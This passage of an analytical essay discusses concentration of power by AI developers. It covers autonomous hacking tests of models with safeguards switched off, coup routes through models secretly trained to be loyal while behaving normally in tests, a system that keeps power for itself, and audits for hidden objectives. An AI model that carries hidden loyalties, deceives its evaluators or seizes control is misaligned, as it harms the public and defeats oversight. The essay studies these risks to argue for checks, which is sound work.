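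The Economist gives two main reasons for their low scores. The first, which is fair, is that they have less control than Ford had. Altman answers to a board that once dismissed him, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has a boss. The second is that their companies employ few people. The ranking may mislead here, because employees give an owner influence over many lives but also make him depend on them. In 1941 Ford's workers shut down his biggest plant with a strike, and within three months he had signed a contract with the union he had fought for years. If machines had done all the work, Ford would have scored lower in the ranking, even though no strike could have stopped him.

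The roughly 5,300 founders and employees who own shares in Anthropic equal about 0.0015 per cent of the American population, a hundredth of the figure for Ford. Such a small group can still have great influence if the company cannot replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But the employees used their power to defeat the board, whose job was to oversee him. Employees will also have less of this power as AI models do more of the research.

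The ranking does not measure what a company's product can do, so two companies with the same sales, staff and owners would get the same score even if one sold cars and the other had a system that could disable a power grid. The Economist does say that few earlier tycoons could have shaped so many industries, and that AI companies are still young.

### Capabilities that companies keep to themselves

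On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not have these weaknesses.

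Their conduct looks responsible, because publishing the methods might have helped criminals, while staying silent would have left others without a reason to hurry to the new standards. But for some time, two companies and one government knew something important about other people's security that those people did not. Outsiders cannot check who saw the findings or what they did with them. In Pettit's terms, everyone else had to hope for a kind master. How much power the knowledge gave depends on how practical an attack would be.

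Telling the government meant that it could watch the companies, but also that one more party knew the secret. Americans can at least vote their government out. A bank in Brazil may rely on the same cryptography, but its customers have no vote in either the companies or the United States.

Public tests of hacking ability give clearer evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network. The institute, a government research body, had given the network stronger security than in its earlier tests and had not planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

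The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into a company with a good security team. But before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model reached the company's "Critical" danger level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

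The institute also ran the tests with the models' safeguards off. Customers get a version with safeguards that should block such attacks, while OpenAI has both versions. Rockefeller's customers could buy the same kerosene that he burned at home, but an AI developer can keep a stronger capability for itself than the one it sells. We can't judge the capability it keeps from prices and sales.

Developers may not keep such an advantage for long. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and the gap later narrowed. The institute warns that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the most recent advances. If they do catch up within months, this competition would leave any single company little time to use its lead to dominate everyone else. It would also increase the danger of misuse, because many more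 people would have the capability and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

### How a small group might use AI to take power

Tyrants have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to turn up for work, and a coup can fail if enough of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. They assume that AI systems will eventually outperform human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and hacking, work in enormous numbers, and do what the people controlling them want.

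They describe several routes to power, which could combine. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model that is loyal to him but behaves normally in tests. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass on the loyalty, and the army might end up buying systems that secretly served him. Or a few people could use a model far better than anyone else's before the public knew it existed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) sketches a scenario of this last kind, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends.

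The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot of 100 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot of five has a 77 per cent chance. AI that did the work of the other 95 people would remove most of the risk of exposure, even if the plot had no more support.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The joint statement on cryptography confirms that developers have powerful models that the public cannot use, and researchers have deliberately trained models to hide their goals. But no one has shown that an AI system can keep control of a country for its owner, which would take physical force and some public acceptance.

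*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on political scientists' research into coups. Under its definition, AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them is not enough to make an event a coup. The paper also uses Naunihal Singh's finding that soldiers decide whether to obey partly by looking for signs of who is in control and who has support. If AI could fake those signs convincingly, plotters might succeed without robot soldiers, and so with less advanced technology than Davidson and his co-authors mostly consider.

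One good objection to the scenario is that the plotters need a large lead over everyone else, and so far the lead among AI developers has been short and has often changed hands. Davidson and his co-authors answer that AI systems doing AI research might suddenly widen it. Another is that the plotters have to trust their system, since one that could seize a country for them might keep it. That ought to put off a careful plotter, but a reckless one might try anyway, and everyone else would then face the system, a worse danger than the plotter.

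The most dangerous plotter may be a head of state, who already commands an army. Anthropic, a private company, acted as a check on the government when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Giving the government control of the most capable AI systems would protect people from the companies but leave fewer checks on the government.

Countries have long tried to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces, so that one part can resist another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies the idea to AI and warns that it works only if no single group can block every way of recovering. Suppose the army, the police and the courts each buy AI from a different developer, but all three developers rent computers from the same cloud company. The cloud company could then shut down all three suppliers at once.

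### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by doing something useful for someone else. Carvalho makes a similar point about public schools and the vote.

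If machines do the work, people have less to spend, which weakens the first reason, and a strike no longer hurts anyone, which removes the second. Ordinary competition can bring this about. A firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that leaves decisions to AI, so investors will prefer the rival. Young people will stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives employers another reason to use machines. The companies that gain can then spend part of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

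Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture. Until now, a movement whose ideas destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such a movement going with few human believers.

In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions may be flourishing although they have little influence over the countries they live in. In the worse outcome, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so rising wages would not mean that workers were safe.

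This scenario could happen without any robber barons, since each firm could win its customers with a better and cheaper product. Folsom's market entrepreneurs might bring it about faster than a lazy monopolist would. The owners could also lose control if they had to hand over more and more decisions to keep up with competitors.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious weakness, because developers need government permission for much of what they do, and voters who had lost their jobs could elect politicians who refused it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that AI companies would use their wealth to weaken such resistance. They may be right in the long run, but the industry's political spending in 2026 did not make its executives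 popular.

The final step, from powerlessness to possible extinction, seems to me to follow least well from the others, because it requires voters and owners to keep giving way even when people cannot feed themselves.

Their claim that it is not enough for each AI system to obey its designer is much stronger. Systems that each do so can still together produce a result that none of the designers wants, just as drivers in full control of their cars can still get stuck in a traffic jam.

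### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

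They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. "Power centralization" had the fourth-highest average severity, very close behind the top three.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
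| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought practical efforts would cut the risk from an AI race by more than half, but the risk from centralised power by only about two fifths. One of them explained that the organisations developing AI are often also best placed to benefit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included centralised power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

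The experts' 18 per cent figure is for a category that included unfair distribution of benefits as well as concentrated power, so it is not the chance of a coup. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. These are very different outcomes, and the last is not enormous by the standards of the AI industry. A 7 per cent fall from Anthropic's first share price would be a paper loss of more than $100 billion, although Saeri and colleagues did not have share prices in mind.

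The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members specialised in AI risks, some had put themselves forward, and only 20 per cent of those invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. They also found that the panel disagreed particularly widely about centralised power, which has no past frequency to guide an estimate. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but it gives little reason to put the probability at 18 per cent rather than, say, 3 per cent.

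### Checks on conduct and control

Some heads of AI companies share the worry. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes Amodei as saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the industry's concentration of power, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Under the Grinnell rule, American law allows a monopoly that comes from historic accident, so a court might find the kind of power that worried Amodei lawful. His unease does him credit, but it does not protect anyone, since he could change his mind or lose his job.

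Governments have dealt with such power before without first deciding whether its holder was a captain of industry or a robber baron. During the financial panic of 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan personally did the work of a central bank. The Economist notes that Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly so that the country would not have to depend on a private banker for another rescue.

For AI, one such check is to let outsiders test the models. The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models without their safeguards, so it learned much more about their capabilities than it could have from the public versions. Evaluators also need access while a company is still using a model internally. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, so tests required only before release could have come too late.

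Auditors can also look for secret loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but a plotter would probably hide a loyalty more carefully, and a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find.

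Tests and audits show what a model can do, but not how company insiders use it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want limits on secret use. Developers would train their models to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own leaders, seize power, and would keep records of how staff used the most capable systems. They would also give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities, so that no small group had sole access. This last proposal carries a risk, because each additional group might misuse a capability or let someone steal it. It suits defensive uses, such as finding flaws in one's own network, better than offensive ones.

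In the miller's village, a similar check would be a second lock on the gate, with someone else holding the key. The miller would keep her mill and her profits, and nobody would have to accuse her of getting them unfairly. If the villagers gave the key to the lord, she could no longer flood them on her own, but she and the lord could still do it together. An elected keyholder would be safer, provided the villagers could find out when someone had used the key.
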